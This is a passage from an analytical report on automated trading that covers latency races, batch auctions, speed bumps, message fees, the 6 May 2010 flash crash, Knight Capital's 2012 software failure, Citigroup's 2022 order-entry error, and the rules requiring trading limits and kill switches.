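People can therefore review the rule beforehand and the results afterwards, but they cannot approve individual trades. They can test the code, cap how much the agent may buy, watch its total position and switch it off. People still control each agent in these ways, but they react much more slowly than it trades.

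Competition also gives firms a reason to cut the checks that run before a trade, since each check takes time. In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish and colleagues argued that changing the market's design would remove the incentive to sacrifice robust code for speed. Boards in Critch's story made a similar sacrifice when they told their software to stop checking in. A trading firm can keep every safeguard, but how much business it loses by doing so depends on its rivals.

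Being faster by a fraction of a microsecond probably does little for the public. Taibi and colleagues tested whether each group's orders moved the price towards or away from its level 15 seconds later. The second-fastest group did best. The very fastest group did about as well as ordinary traders, which suggests that it mostly reacts to what others have done and adds little information of its own.

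### Batch auctions

Budish and colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then matches them all at one price. Suppose the exchange in the fund example held an auction every tenth of a second. The market maker's cancellation and the nine orders to buy would usually arrive within the same interval, so the cancellation would take effect before the auction even if it arrived last.

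If the market maker missed the news altogether, the nine buyers would compete on price instead of speed. They would bid the price up to nearly $100.05, so the market maker would lose very little. A firm with a 10-microsecond lead would benefit only if the news came just before the end of an interval, which would happen about one time in 10,000. If the auctions were only microseconds apart, however, that lead would matter again.

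Taiwan's stock exchange, one of the 20 largest in the world, tested this idea in reverse on 23 March 2020, when it switched from matching orders in auctions every five seconds to continuous trading. Taipei Times (2020) reported that the exchange expected the switch to make trading more efficient and give people more information before they traded. The timing was bad for research, because the pandemic sell-off that month had just erased $340 billion of market value in two weeks.

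Indriawan and colleagues compared the change in the cost of trading shares in Taiwan's 100 largest companies with the change for similar companies in South Korea, which faced the pandemic at about the same time. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens* (2022) used Hong Kong for comparison and reached the opposite conclusion. Citadel Securities is a market maker, so it has a commercial interest in how exchanges work.

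| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Matched shares in South Korea | The Hong Kong market |
| Period before | November 2019 to January 2020 | One year |
| Period after | May to July 2020 | One year |
| Measure of trading cost | Effective spread | Price volatility over two minutes |
| Trading cost | Up 5.1% | Down about 5%, without adjusting for Hong Kong |
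| Volatility | Up 5.4% | Down 18% |
| Trading volume | Up 5.8% | Up 15% |

The 5.1% increase combines two opposite changes. The amount by which prices moved against market makers after a trade rose by 36%, as one would expect if sniping had become more common. The rest of the effective spread, which covers market makers' other costs and their profits, fell by 11%. Indriawan and colleagues suggest that market makers may have found it easier to sell unwanted shares once they no longer had to wait for the next auction. For the least traded third of companies, the two changes cancelled out, so trading cost the same as before.

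Both teams had difficulty measuring what trading cost before the switch, because an auction has no running quotes to buy and sell. Indriawan and colleagues treated the best orders left over after each auction as if they were quotes. This is an approximation, but it at least uses prices at which people were willing to trade. Citadel Securities assumed that the spread was about as large as the typical price movement over two minutes. But prices also move because of news, so this measure can fall when the spread has not.

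Citadel Securities also overstates some of the effects. Trading volume rose by 95% in Taiwan and by 80% in Hong Kong, and Citadel Securities presents the difference of 15 percentage points as a 15% gain. If Taiwan's volume had grown as fast as Hong Kong's, it would have been about 8% lower. The same correction reduces the fall in volatility from 18% to 16%.

Citadel Securities' better argument is that the number of shares on offer across the five best price levels more than doubled, from about 600,000 to 1.3 million, while Hong Kong saw no such change. Indriawan and colleagues found slightly fewer shares at the single best price. Both findings could be true if market makers kept their best offers small, because snipers take those first, and offered more shares at less attractive prices. Small trades would then have become more expensive and some very large ones cheaper. But the findings still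 conflict for the busiest shares, where Citadel Securities reports the biggest improvement and Indriawan and colleagues report the biggest increase in costs.

Neither comparison completely removes the pandemic's effects. Citadel Securities' two years include the most turbulent weeks. Indriawan and colleagues left out February to April in their main analysis and got similar results when they put those months back. In an earlier version of the paper, Shkilko and his co-authors also showed that effective spreads jumped on 23 March and stayed at the new level. This suggests that the switch caused the jump, because the pandemic had already been unsettling markets for weeks. Korea was also an imperfect comparison because it had banned short selling (bets on falling prices) a week earlier and kept the ban through the summer.

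On balance, the evidence favours the conclusion of Indriawan and colleagues, because their measure is closer to what traders pay. The evidence supports the theory that auctions protect market makers from snipers, but the savings for investors look modest and vary between shares. Taiwan's five-second interval between auctions was also long enough to create costs of its own, so a market with ten auctions a second might do better.

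### Speed bumps

A speed bump, a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders, is a smaller change than a batch auction. Delaying every message equally does not help the market maker, because the messages still arrive in the same order. To protect stale offers, the exchange has to let their prices change while the snipers' orders are delayed.

IEX, an American exchange, delays incoming messages by 350 microseconds, but its own computers can update certain orders without the delay when prices move elsewhere. Toronto's Alpha exchange introduced a different kind of delay in 2015. Orders that would trade against existing offers had to wait one to three milliseconds, while many orders that added new offers could skip the wait. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf found in *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017) that fast market makers on Alpha benefited, but trading conditions across the Canadian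 market got worse.

This can happen because most shares trade on several exchanges at once. When a big investor starts buying on all of them, market makers on the delayed exchange see the first trades elsewhere and cancel their offers to sell before the rest of the order reaches them. The delayed exchange gets the harmless small orders, and market makers on the other exchanges charge more because they are left with the risky ones. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites a model by Brolley and Cimon with a similar effect, in which a delay on one exchange concentrates informed trading on the faster one.

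Ibikunle and colleagues found that fast trading declined after another American exchange, NYSE Amex, introduced a speed bump in 2017. They used the decline to check their measure of fast trading, and it does not show whether investors were better off. A speed bump may drive away market makers as well as snipers, and the two departures would have opposite effects on the spread.

### Message fees, limits and taxes

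Firms in a race send many orders that fail, so an exchange could discourage racing by charging for each message. London already had such a charge in the period Aquilina and colleagues studied. Most snipers used orders that had to trade at once or expire, and each of these cost a penny. With about three participants competing for a £2 prize, the average participant could expect around 60 pence, so the fee made almost no difference. Firms could also avoid it by sending an ordinary order and cancelling it immediately. The exchange also charged five pence a message to traders who sent at least 500 orders for every trade, but few seem to have reached that level.

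A much higher fee would be harder to ignore, but market makers would also have to pay it each time they updated their prices. Taibi and colleagues cite Friederich and Payne's research on a European levy that reduced fast trading but also made the market work less well.

Taxes on trades have a similar problem. Taiwan taxes share sales at 0.3% of their value, or 0.15% for market makers, and these rates did not change when the exchange stopped using auctions. Both rates are far higher than the half a basis point (0.005%) the races cost investors in London, yet trading volume and market makers' losses to better-timed orders rose after the switch. They might have risen further without the tax, but the tax was not enough to cancel out the effect of the new design.

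Eurex tried limiting the number of messages. Deutsche Börse, which owns Eurex, acknowledges in *Insights into trading system dynamics* that the first few bytes of a message reserve its place in the queue, which gives traders a reason to start sending before they know whether they want to trade. In 2020 Eurex set up special addresses where firms could send these false starts so that its network could discard them.

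Eurex also limits each connection to 30,000 messages a second. The French trading firm Mosaic Finance complained that rivals were evading this limit by sending millions of malformed data packets that the exchange's counters missed, according to Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*. Mosaic said the practice gained its rivals up to 6.4 billionths of a second and made them four times as likely to arrive first. Eurex maintained that the practice was within its rules, and a court dismissed Mosaic's case on procedural grounds. Eurex then announced that the limit would cover every packet from 20 April 2026. The dispute shows how hard it is to limit one way of being faster while the reward for arriving first stays the same.

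### Why exchanges may not end the race themselves

An exchange could end most sniping on its own market by holding auctions, but Budish, Lee and Shim explain in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2021) why it may not want to. American traders can easily send an order to whichever exchange is cheapest, so competition keeps trading fees low. But a firm that wants to win races on a particular exchange needs that exchange's fastest data and space for its computers in that exchange's building, which only the exchange can sell. In a talk summarised by a16z crypto, an investment firm, Budish says that modern exchanges make their money from data and speed, not trading fees.

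Suppose an exchange earns $10 million a year from selling speed. If it switches to auctions, it loses that income but may attract investors who want better prices, and for a year the extra business might bring in $15 million. Then its rivals copy the auctions to win their customers back. The exchange loses the extra business, and no exchange can sell speed for much any more. An exchange that foresees this will prefer to keep selling speed, especially if the switch is expensive. A newcomer with no speed business to lose has more reason to try auctions, but it too has to expect established exchanges to copy it if it succeeds.

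Indriawan and colleagues give a different reason for exchanges to keep continuous trading, which is that they see trading volume as a major source of exchanges' income. After the auctions ended in Taiwan, volume rose even though trading had become more expensive, probably because the snipers' own trades added to it. Exchanges have reason to keep continuous trading whether they earn more from volume or from selling speed.

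Regulators could require all exchanges to change at once, so that none had to fear losing business to a faster rival, but they have not agreed on whether to intervene. Where a regulator has allowed auctions, exchanges have usually added them to continuous trading. In 2021 the American regulator let the exchange operator Cboe hold periodic auctions on one of its smaller exchanges, and Cboe planned to keep continuous trading there too.

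## The crash of 6 May 2010 and the pause that ended it

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The Dow Jones index of large companies fell by around 9%, according to IESE Business School's *Market liquidity* (2026). Traders now call such an episode a flash crash. Many firms had agents in the market that afternoon, and presumably hardly any of those firms wanted a crash.

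The US regulators of futures (the CFTC) and shares (the SEC) investigated the crash, and their staff published a joint report in September 2010. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the report's main account at length in *The Flash Crash* (2017). The regulators had based part of that account on an early version of this paper, so the report and the paper do not independently confirm each other.

### From 2:32 to 3:08

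The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Budish and colleagues compared the same contract with SPY, a New York fund. One E-mini contract was worth a little over $50,000.

In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) wrote that worsening economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and that by mid-afternoon sellers were having trouble finding buyers. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it already owned. It used a program set to sell 9% as many contracts as the whole market had traded in the previous minute, with no minimum price and no minimum time for completing the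 sale.

Fast traders, other intermediaries and some long-term investors bought many of these contracts at first. Arbitrageurs, who profit when the same thing has different prices in two markets, bought E-minis and sold SPY or individual shares. That spread the selling from Chicago to New York.

The fast traders did not want to keep the contracts they had bought, so shortly before the low they sold about 2,000 at whatever prices they could get. They were competing with the mutual fund's program, and the price dropped further. By 2:45:28 the order book contained offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. The program still had about 40,000 to sell.

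At that moment the CME's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. Many individual shares kept falling for another minute or two, but by 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its earlier price and most shares were trading normally again.

### How the program's selling fed on itself

A seller limited to 9% of trading usually moves the price only a little, because other people are doing plenty of business. Kirilenko and colleagues report that about 99 E-mini contracts a second, or 5,900 a minute, changed hands on the three previous days. At that volume, the program would have sold about 530 a minute and taken more than two hours to finish. It sold about 35,000 in the 13 minutes before the pause, or 2,600 a minute.

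The program used trading volume to measure how much the market could absorb, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. According to the joint report, fast traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, nearly half of all trading, and ended up with only about 200 more contracts than they started with. The program's formula counted all of those trades. Kyle's conference slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (2014), describe the resulting loop, in which selling raised volume and higher volume made the program sell more.

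The arithmetic is simple. Suppose other business comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. If the program sells *s* contracts in one minute, it sells this many in the next:

0.09 × (10,000 + *m* × *s*)

| Minute | Contracts sold if *m* is 1 | Contracts sold if *m* is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
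| 2 | 981 | 1,710 |
| 3 | 988 | 2,439 |
| 4 | 989 | 3,095 |
| Level it approaches | 989 | 9,000 |

If *m*, the number of times each contract changes hands, is more than about eleven, the selling keeps speeding up until the program has sold everything. Nobody knows the true value of *m* on 6 May. The market was already busy before the program started, so the loop probably explains only part of the difference between 530 contracts a minute and 2,600.

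The same company had sold a comparable number of contracts before, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The joint report says that the first 75,000 took more than five hours to sell that time, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. The programs followed the company's instructions both times, but the instructions on 6 May were much worse. A minimum price would have broken the loop, because the program would have stopped selling once the price fell below it, regardless of trading volume.

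### Five seconds without trades

The CME's pause, called Stop Logic, deals with another kind of loop. Some traders give the exchange stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and one such sale can trigger the next. Before carrying out a chain of stop orders, the CME's computers check whether it would move the price too far for the number of offers in the order book. For the E-mini, the limit was 6 index points, or about half a percent.

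If the chain would exceed the limit, all trading in that contract stops for between 5 and 20 seconds, depending on the contract. Traders can still submit, change and cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then matches the waiting orders in a single batch auction, like the one that opens each trading day, and continuous trading resumes.

The pause did not stop the big seller. According to the joint report, the seller's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising. It must have sold its last 40,000 contracts at an average of more than 7,000 a minute, nearly three times as fast as during the fall. If the pause helped, it did so by giving buyers time to return.

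The evidence that the pause helped is mostly its timing. The price was falling quickly until the second when trading stopped, and it steadied almost as soon as trading resumed. The E-mini had become so cheap that buyers might have come back without a pause, and one event cannot rule that out. But so few buy orders were left that even a modest sale could have pushed the price much lower before those buyers arrived.

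The market stopped at 2:45:28 under a rule the CME had written in advance. No official made the decision at that moment, and five seconds would not have been enough to consult the firms involved. Because the E-mini traded nowhere else, the rule applied to every buyer and seller of the contract at once.

### Shares at a penny

Individual shares had no such protection, and some continued to fall after the E-mini began to recover. In testimony to Congress that month, the SEC reported that Procter & Gamble had fallen by about 36% and 3M by about 18%. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, opened above $40, traded at a penny, and closed above $40 again. *“Flash Crash” on May 6, 2010* (2011), an article in the Review of Futures Markets, reports that Procter & Gamble reached its lowest price at 2:47:15 and Accenture at 2:47:54, about two minutes after the pause in Chicago.

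The New York Stock Exchange had a safeguard that switched a share from automatic to slower trading when its price moved too quickly. It took effect for Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and for Accenture at 2:46:10, but both shares reached their lows more than a minute later. The slowdown could not stop the fall because the shares also traded on a dozen other exchanges, where sellers could send their orders instead.

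There were few genuine buyers on those other exchanges either. According to the joint report, many market makers had set their systems to pause automatically after large price movements so that staff could check whether the data were right and how much risk the firm was taking. Some then resumed with less attractive offers, and others withdrew altogether. A firm that supervises its agents carefully should make such checks, but they removed offers to buy just as more people needed to sell.

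Some order books had only stub quotes left. Market makers who had to quote prices at all times but did not want to trade could post prices that nobody would normally accept, such as a penny to buy or $100,000 to sell. The fall triggered ordinary investors' stop orders, which then reached these quotes. Brokers' computers sold at the best price available, as their customers had instructed, even when that price was a penny.

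After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades at prices at least 60% away from the share's price at 2:40. The rule covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds between 2:40 and 3:00, many of them from ordinary investors. For a share that had cost $40 at 2:40, the exchanges would cancel a sale at $16 but not one at $17. Procter & Gamble fell by less than 60%, so an investor who had sold it at its lowest price had to bear the loss.

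Cancelling trades gave the worst-affected sellers their shares back, but only after the panic, so it could not stop the fall. It may also discourage people from buying in the next panic. Suppose a trader bought the $40 share for $15 and resold it for $30. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader has sold a share it does not own and must buy another for about $40, which turns a $15 gain into a loss of about $10. The joint report noted that uncertainty about which trades would stand made firms less willing to trade. Regulators later adopted clearer cancellation rules, as well as pauses that halt trading in a single share on all exchanges at once.

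### The fast traders' part in the fall

Kirilenko and colleagues could examine what the fast traders did because the CFTC gave them a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. More than 15,000 accounts had traded, and the researchers sorted them by behaviour because the E-mini has no official market makers.

| Class | How they identified it | What it did on 6 May |
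|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | The 16 busiest of the accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but never held much | 29% of trading, with combined holdings of at most about 4,000 contracts |
| Market makers | The other accounts of that kind, about 190 on an average day | 9% of trading, with combined holdings of at most 1,500 contracts |
| Long-term sellers and buyers | Traded at least 10 contracts and ended the day with a net sale or purchase of at least 15% of that amount | During the fall, sold 33,944 more contracts than they bought |
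| Opportunistic traders | All remaining accounts with at least 10 contracts | Bought most of the difference, probably while selling shares elsewhere |
| Small traders | Traded fewer than 10 contracts | Less than 1% of trading |

The classes for fast traders and market makers are based on trading in the three days before the crash. If they had been based on trading during the crash, an account that changed its behavior then might have dropped out of its class, and the comparison would have missed the change.

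The team compared the change in each group's holdings every second with the price movements in that second and the previous 20. Market makers usually bought when the price fell and sold when it rose, which steadies the market. Fast traders did the opposite over the first few seconds. On the earlier days, they made 34% of all sales to existing buy offers, but 55% of such sales among the last 100 contracts before a price drop. Their share fell to 15% at the new price. This is the pattern one would expect from sniping.

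Unlike the market makers, the fast traders hardly changed their behaviour as prices fell. They bought as the mutual fund sold, reached their usual limits, and then sold what they held. They did not start the crash, and their limits were far too small for them to absorb it.

The same behaviour can do more harm when the market has changed. The fast traders sold their 2,000 contracts into an order book that was already nearly empty. Kyle says that they first dampened the fall and then made it worse, which fits their early buying and later sales. The published study is more cautious about cause and effect, because prices and traders' holdings influence each other. It also covers only completed trades, not cancelled offers to buy, so it may miss one of the main ways fast traders could have deepened the fall.

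### Other explanations

*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), by Menkveld and Yueshen, puts more weight on a breakdown in arbitrage between markets. Normally, a large seller of E-minis can also reach buyers of SPY and individual shares, because arbitrageurs buy in one market and resell in another. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller can reach only buyers of E-minis.

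A warning sign appeared seconds before the steepest fall, when prices for the same thing, which arbitrageurs usually keep close together, moved unusually far apart. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, reports this for the E-mini and SPY, and for the 31 shares that fell the most. 3M's price on the BATS exchange moved away from its price on other exchanges just before the plunge. INSEAD Knowledge, the magazine of Yueshen's business school, adds that the E-mini later recovered more slowly than SPY, as one would expect if the mutual fund was still selling E-minis to a limited group of buyers.

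The order of events supports this explanation but does not prove it. Arbitrageurs may have stopped because prices had become too unstable, in which case the selling partly caused the breakdown. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. Their account also partly complements the one in the joint report, since it explains why buyers were missing, while the program explains why so many were needed.

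Some analysts doubted that the program had pushed the price down. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the program had never taken offers to buy and had only posted offers to sell, which others then accepted. Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of its orders were posted offers and half were market orders, which trade immediately at the best price available. Posted offers also add to the supply, however, so the difference matters less than it might seem.

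In 2015 the American authorities also blamed Navinder Sarao, a British trader who worked from his parents' house in London. They charged him with spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before they trade to mislead others about supply and demand. On the day of the crash he had used a program to keep large offers to sell just above the market price. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016.

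His plea establishes that he manipulated the market, but not that he caused the crash. According to the charges, he switched off the program at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. His offers may have weakened the market by discouraging buyers earlier in the afternoon, but the same would be true of other large offers to sell. Aldrich and co-authors, whose study is described in WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash*, concluded that the charges were probably overblown. They also found that the official data feed began to report increasingly old prices for SPY at about the time the crash started. Old prices could have misled arbitrageurs, although a burst of trading could also have slowed the feed.

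Researchers cannot see the instructions in most of the programs that traded that day, so they may never know how much each cause contributed. Chilton concluded that there was no single culprit, which is probably right, but some causes mattered more than others. The mutual fund's program was by far the largest known source of selling, and the shortage of buyers turned that selling into a collapse.

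### What one firm's off-switch could have done

The mutual fund company could probably have prevented most of the crash on its own by stopping its program at 2:35. It controlled the program, and the ten minutes left before the pause were ample time to act. Long-term investors sold 33,944 more contracts than they bought during the fall, and the program alone sold about 35,000. Without the program, their sales and purchases would have been almost equal. This calculation is rough, because some investors bought only after the program had lowered the E-mini's price.

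In this respect the crash differs from the invented case of the hundred firms, in which stopping a single seller changed nothing. The company also had a selfish reason to stop, since it was selling at terrible prices. But it may have had no way to recognise its own part in the fall. It was selling because it feared a drop in prices, so a sudden drop could easily have looked like proof that it had been right to sell. By 2:45, stopping the company would no longer have been enough, because the fast traders were selling too and almost nobody was left to buy.

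For a market maker, switching off has the opposite effect, because it removes offers to buy. But one firm's choice makes little difference either way. The roughly 190 market makers never held more than a combined 1,500 contracts, or about eight each. Together with the fast traders, they never held more than 6,000, less than a fifth of what long-term investors needed to sell. Even if all of them had been willing to hold twice as much, they would have held less than two-fifths of that amount.

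A market maker who stayed would therefore have risked heavy losses without saving the market, so leaving was sensible. The joint report noted that many firms have their own versions of a trading pause, and that one firm's withdrawal may not matter much, but a crisis can develop when many withdraw at once. The CME's pause, by contrast, stopped the selling for everyone while still allowing the exchange to collect new offers to buy.

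## Knight Capital and Citigroup: firms that lost control of their own trading

On 1 August 2012, a program at the American broker Knight Capital sent out millions of orders that nobody at the firm wanted, whereas the program that sold so heavily in the crash of 2010 was following its owner's instructions. Knight, which handled roughly a tenth of all trading in American shares at the time, took about 45 minutes to stop its program. The mistake cost the firm more than $460 million.

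### How Knight's old code came back

The program, called SMARS, took orders from other parts of Knight's system and split them into smaller ones, which it sent to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the failure to a piece of code called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using it in 2003 but had left it on its servers. The code sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of SMARS and never retested Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the customer's order was complete.

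In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors. Orders for the scheme carried a flag, a yes-or-no setting that told SMARS to use the new code. Years earlier, the same flag had switched on Power Peg. Reusing it would have been harmless if the new code had replaced the old code on all eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work.

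When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers worked properly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders however many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS never received that record. The faulty code turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold $3.15 billion of other shares it did not have.

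### What would have stopped it, and when

Knight had an early warning. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, its computers sent staff 97 e-mails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to any order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. The monitoring screen did not display the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. SMARS stayed connected to the market while technicians looked for the cause. During the search, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and the flag then switched on Power Peg there too.

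Several ordinary precautions could have prevented or shortened the episode.

| When | What could have caught the fault |
|---|---|
| 2005 | A new test of Power Peg after Knight moved the counter |
| Late July 2012 | A second technician checking all eight servers |
| 1 August, from 8:01 | Somebody reading the error messages |
| Just after 9:30 | Software comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it |
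| Soon afterwards | An automatic stop once the firm's positions passed a limit |
| Any time until about 10:15 | A person disconnecting SMARS |

Knight had little time to act, because its unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. An automatic stop at $2 million would have taken effect almost immediately. If someone had disconnected SMARS after five minutes, Knight would have had about $740 million of unwanted positions at that average pace, instead of $6.65 billion. If the loss had shrunk in proportion, it would have been around $50 million. The saving could have been larger, because the pace was probably slower before the other seven servers began adding to the positions.

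A kill switch, which stops one firm's agent, would have been enough at Knight if somebody had used it promptly, because the orders all came from that one firm. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Other investors got better or worse prices than they should have, but they did not have to stop their own programs to end the problem.

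SMARS was also easy to control in that it could not resist being disconnected. But nobody had told Knight's technicians when to disconnect a faulty system, and the SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance. A technician who isn't sure what is wrong may reasonably hesitate to cut a large broker off from the market mid-morning. It is much easier to decide beforehand how large an unexplained position has to be before someone disconnects the system.

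### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order form had one field for the value of the shares and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the form created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

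The trader checked the value, but in a field that relied on a price feed that was down. Without a price from the feed, the software used −1 as the price, multiplied it by 58 million and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

The system then displayed a window with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader overrode all the others, known as soft blocks, with a single click. A final window showed the value of the remaining trades, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm.

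Citigroup's controls still stopped most of the basket.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them before they left the order form | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading program did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| The program began to sell, then suspended them | 242 | $163 billion |
| Nothing suspended them before the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

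The trader cancelled the orders at 09:10:30, almost 14 minutes after the selling began. Because the program was spreading its sales over the whole day, it had sold only $1.4 billion by then, which was still about 24 times the intended amount.

The teams responsible for monitoring trades did not catch the mistake before the trader did. The team that normally watched such trades was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The covering team was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market, and it called other trading desks and searched the news to find out why prices were dropping. A third team's software filtered out nearly all the alerts it should have shown. That team sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no reply, and followed up four hours later. The trader had found the mistake at 09:07 while checking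 the desk's positions for another reason, and needed several attempts to cancel.

A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have rejected the order before Citigroup sold any shares. The firm's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. London had a hard limit of $2 billion for each company's shares, but 349 orders could add up to almost $700 billion without any of them exceeding it. In March 2020, when the pandemic was making prices jump, Citigroup had also raised the price move needed to suspend sales of a share from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed the change until after the crash.

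Citigroup had received earlier warnings. The PRA, the Bank of England's arm for supervising banks, had criticised the firm's trading controls repeatedly since 2018, according to its *Final Notice* (2024). In May 2018, Citigroup sent an exchange matching orders to buy and sell the same shares. The exchange rejected both for being too large. Staff split up the buy order and sent part of it again but overlooked the sell order, which cost the firm $2.7 million. An outside reviewer later found that Citigroup tested its trading systems one at a time and never tested how an order passed through all of them.

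The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Citigroup also lost $48 million on the trades.

### What Citigroup could not switch off

European share prices fell within minutes. The Stockholm index dropped by as much as 8%, and an index of large European companies outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close. Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* put the temporary loss in market value at €300 billion, more than 200 times what Citigroup sold. This ratio means less than it seems to, because a lower price reduces the value of every share in a company, including the vast majority that nobody is trading.

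There are better reasons to think that other firms' programs deepened the fall. About two-thirds of trading on Nasdaq's Stockholm exchange was algorithmic. Turnover on Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges rose to about five times its normal level for eight minutes, and a director at the Swiss bank Mirabaud blamed the algorithms and stop orders that the mistake had triggered. London's market was closed for a holiday, which left about a quarter less liquidity than usual to absorb the selling. Neither this evidence nor the two regulators' notices separate Citigroup's sales from everyone else's. Other programs almost certainly made the fall worse, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

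A kill switch could have done little, because staff had just over a minute to understand the alerts and cancel everything before prices fell sharply. Citigroup's program started selling at 08:56:40 London time. The sudden drop in the STOXX 600, a broad European index, began at around 08:58 and took about two minutes, according to Cyprus Mail's *Brief crash hits European stocks in holiday-thinned trading* (2022). Stockholm's plunge came before 09:00, about ten minutes before the trader cancelled, so the fall ended while Citigroup was still selling. Buyers may have returned because shares were cheap, and Citigroup's automatic suspensions may also have helped by slowing its sales.

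Suppose another firm had told its agent to sell if the Stockholm index fell by 3%. The agent would be obeying a sensible order from its own principal, like the agents of the hundred firms, and Citigroup could not cancel that order, though the other firm could. If Citigroup's own sales did most of the damage, cancelling them faster would have helped considerably. But Citigroup could not stop other firms' sales once they had begun, or restore offers to buy that other firms had withdrawn. Nasdaq saw no reason to cancel any trades, so anyone whose program had sold near the bottom had to accept the price.

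### The rules that require limits and kill switches

Knight's failures violated the SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, which applies to brokers that can send orders straight to an exchange. These brokers must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset financial limit, that have a mistaken price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

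The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. Knight had reviewed its controls before the accident, but mostly by listing existing ones and confirming that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 its chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing that this fell short of certifying that the controls complied. Five months earlier, another Knight system had used leftover test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without checking whether its other systems could make similar errors.

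The European Union's financial market rules, MiFID II, require a firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, though this cannot reverse trades already made. The firm must also set limits that apply before an order goes out and monitor its trading as it happens. Britain applies the same requirements, but the FCA's case against Citigroup concerned missing and badly set limits, not a missing kill switch.

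The 2022 crash led ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, to organise a review of firms' pre-trade limits in 2024, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. Most firms had such limits, but they often applied and oversaw them differently, and not always robustly, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all ten had adequate limits. However, some had not written down who was responsible for the limits, and some had compliance staff who did not understand the algorithms well enough to question how they traded. The FCA required formal assurances of improvement from two of the ten, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

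In February 2026 ESMA published guidance for national regulators on areas where their supervision had differed, including pre-trade limits, testing and the use of outside suppliers. The guidance is not binding, but CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. It also discusses AI, and Linklaters notes that firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

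Better testing might catch some problems that limits miss. The FCA found that some firms tested their algorithms on too narrow a range of conditions, while the better firms replayed past periods of market stress. A replay can show how one algorithm would have responded to the prices of 2 May 2022, but not how other firms' algorithms would have responded to its orders, because the recorded prices stay the same whatever the algorithm does.

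Regulators also looked beyond the individual firm. The 2022 crash was one of the events that prompted ESMA to issue guidance on circuit breakers, according to Magyar Nemzeti Bank's *ESMA puts forward expectations towards effective circuit breaker implementation*.

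## Circuit breakers in use, 2015 to 2025

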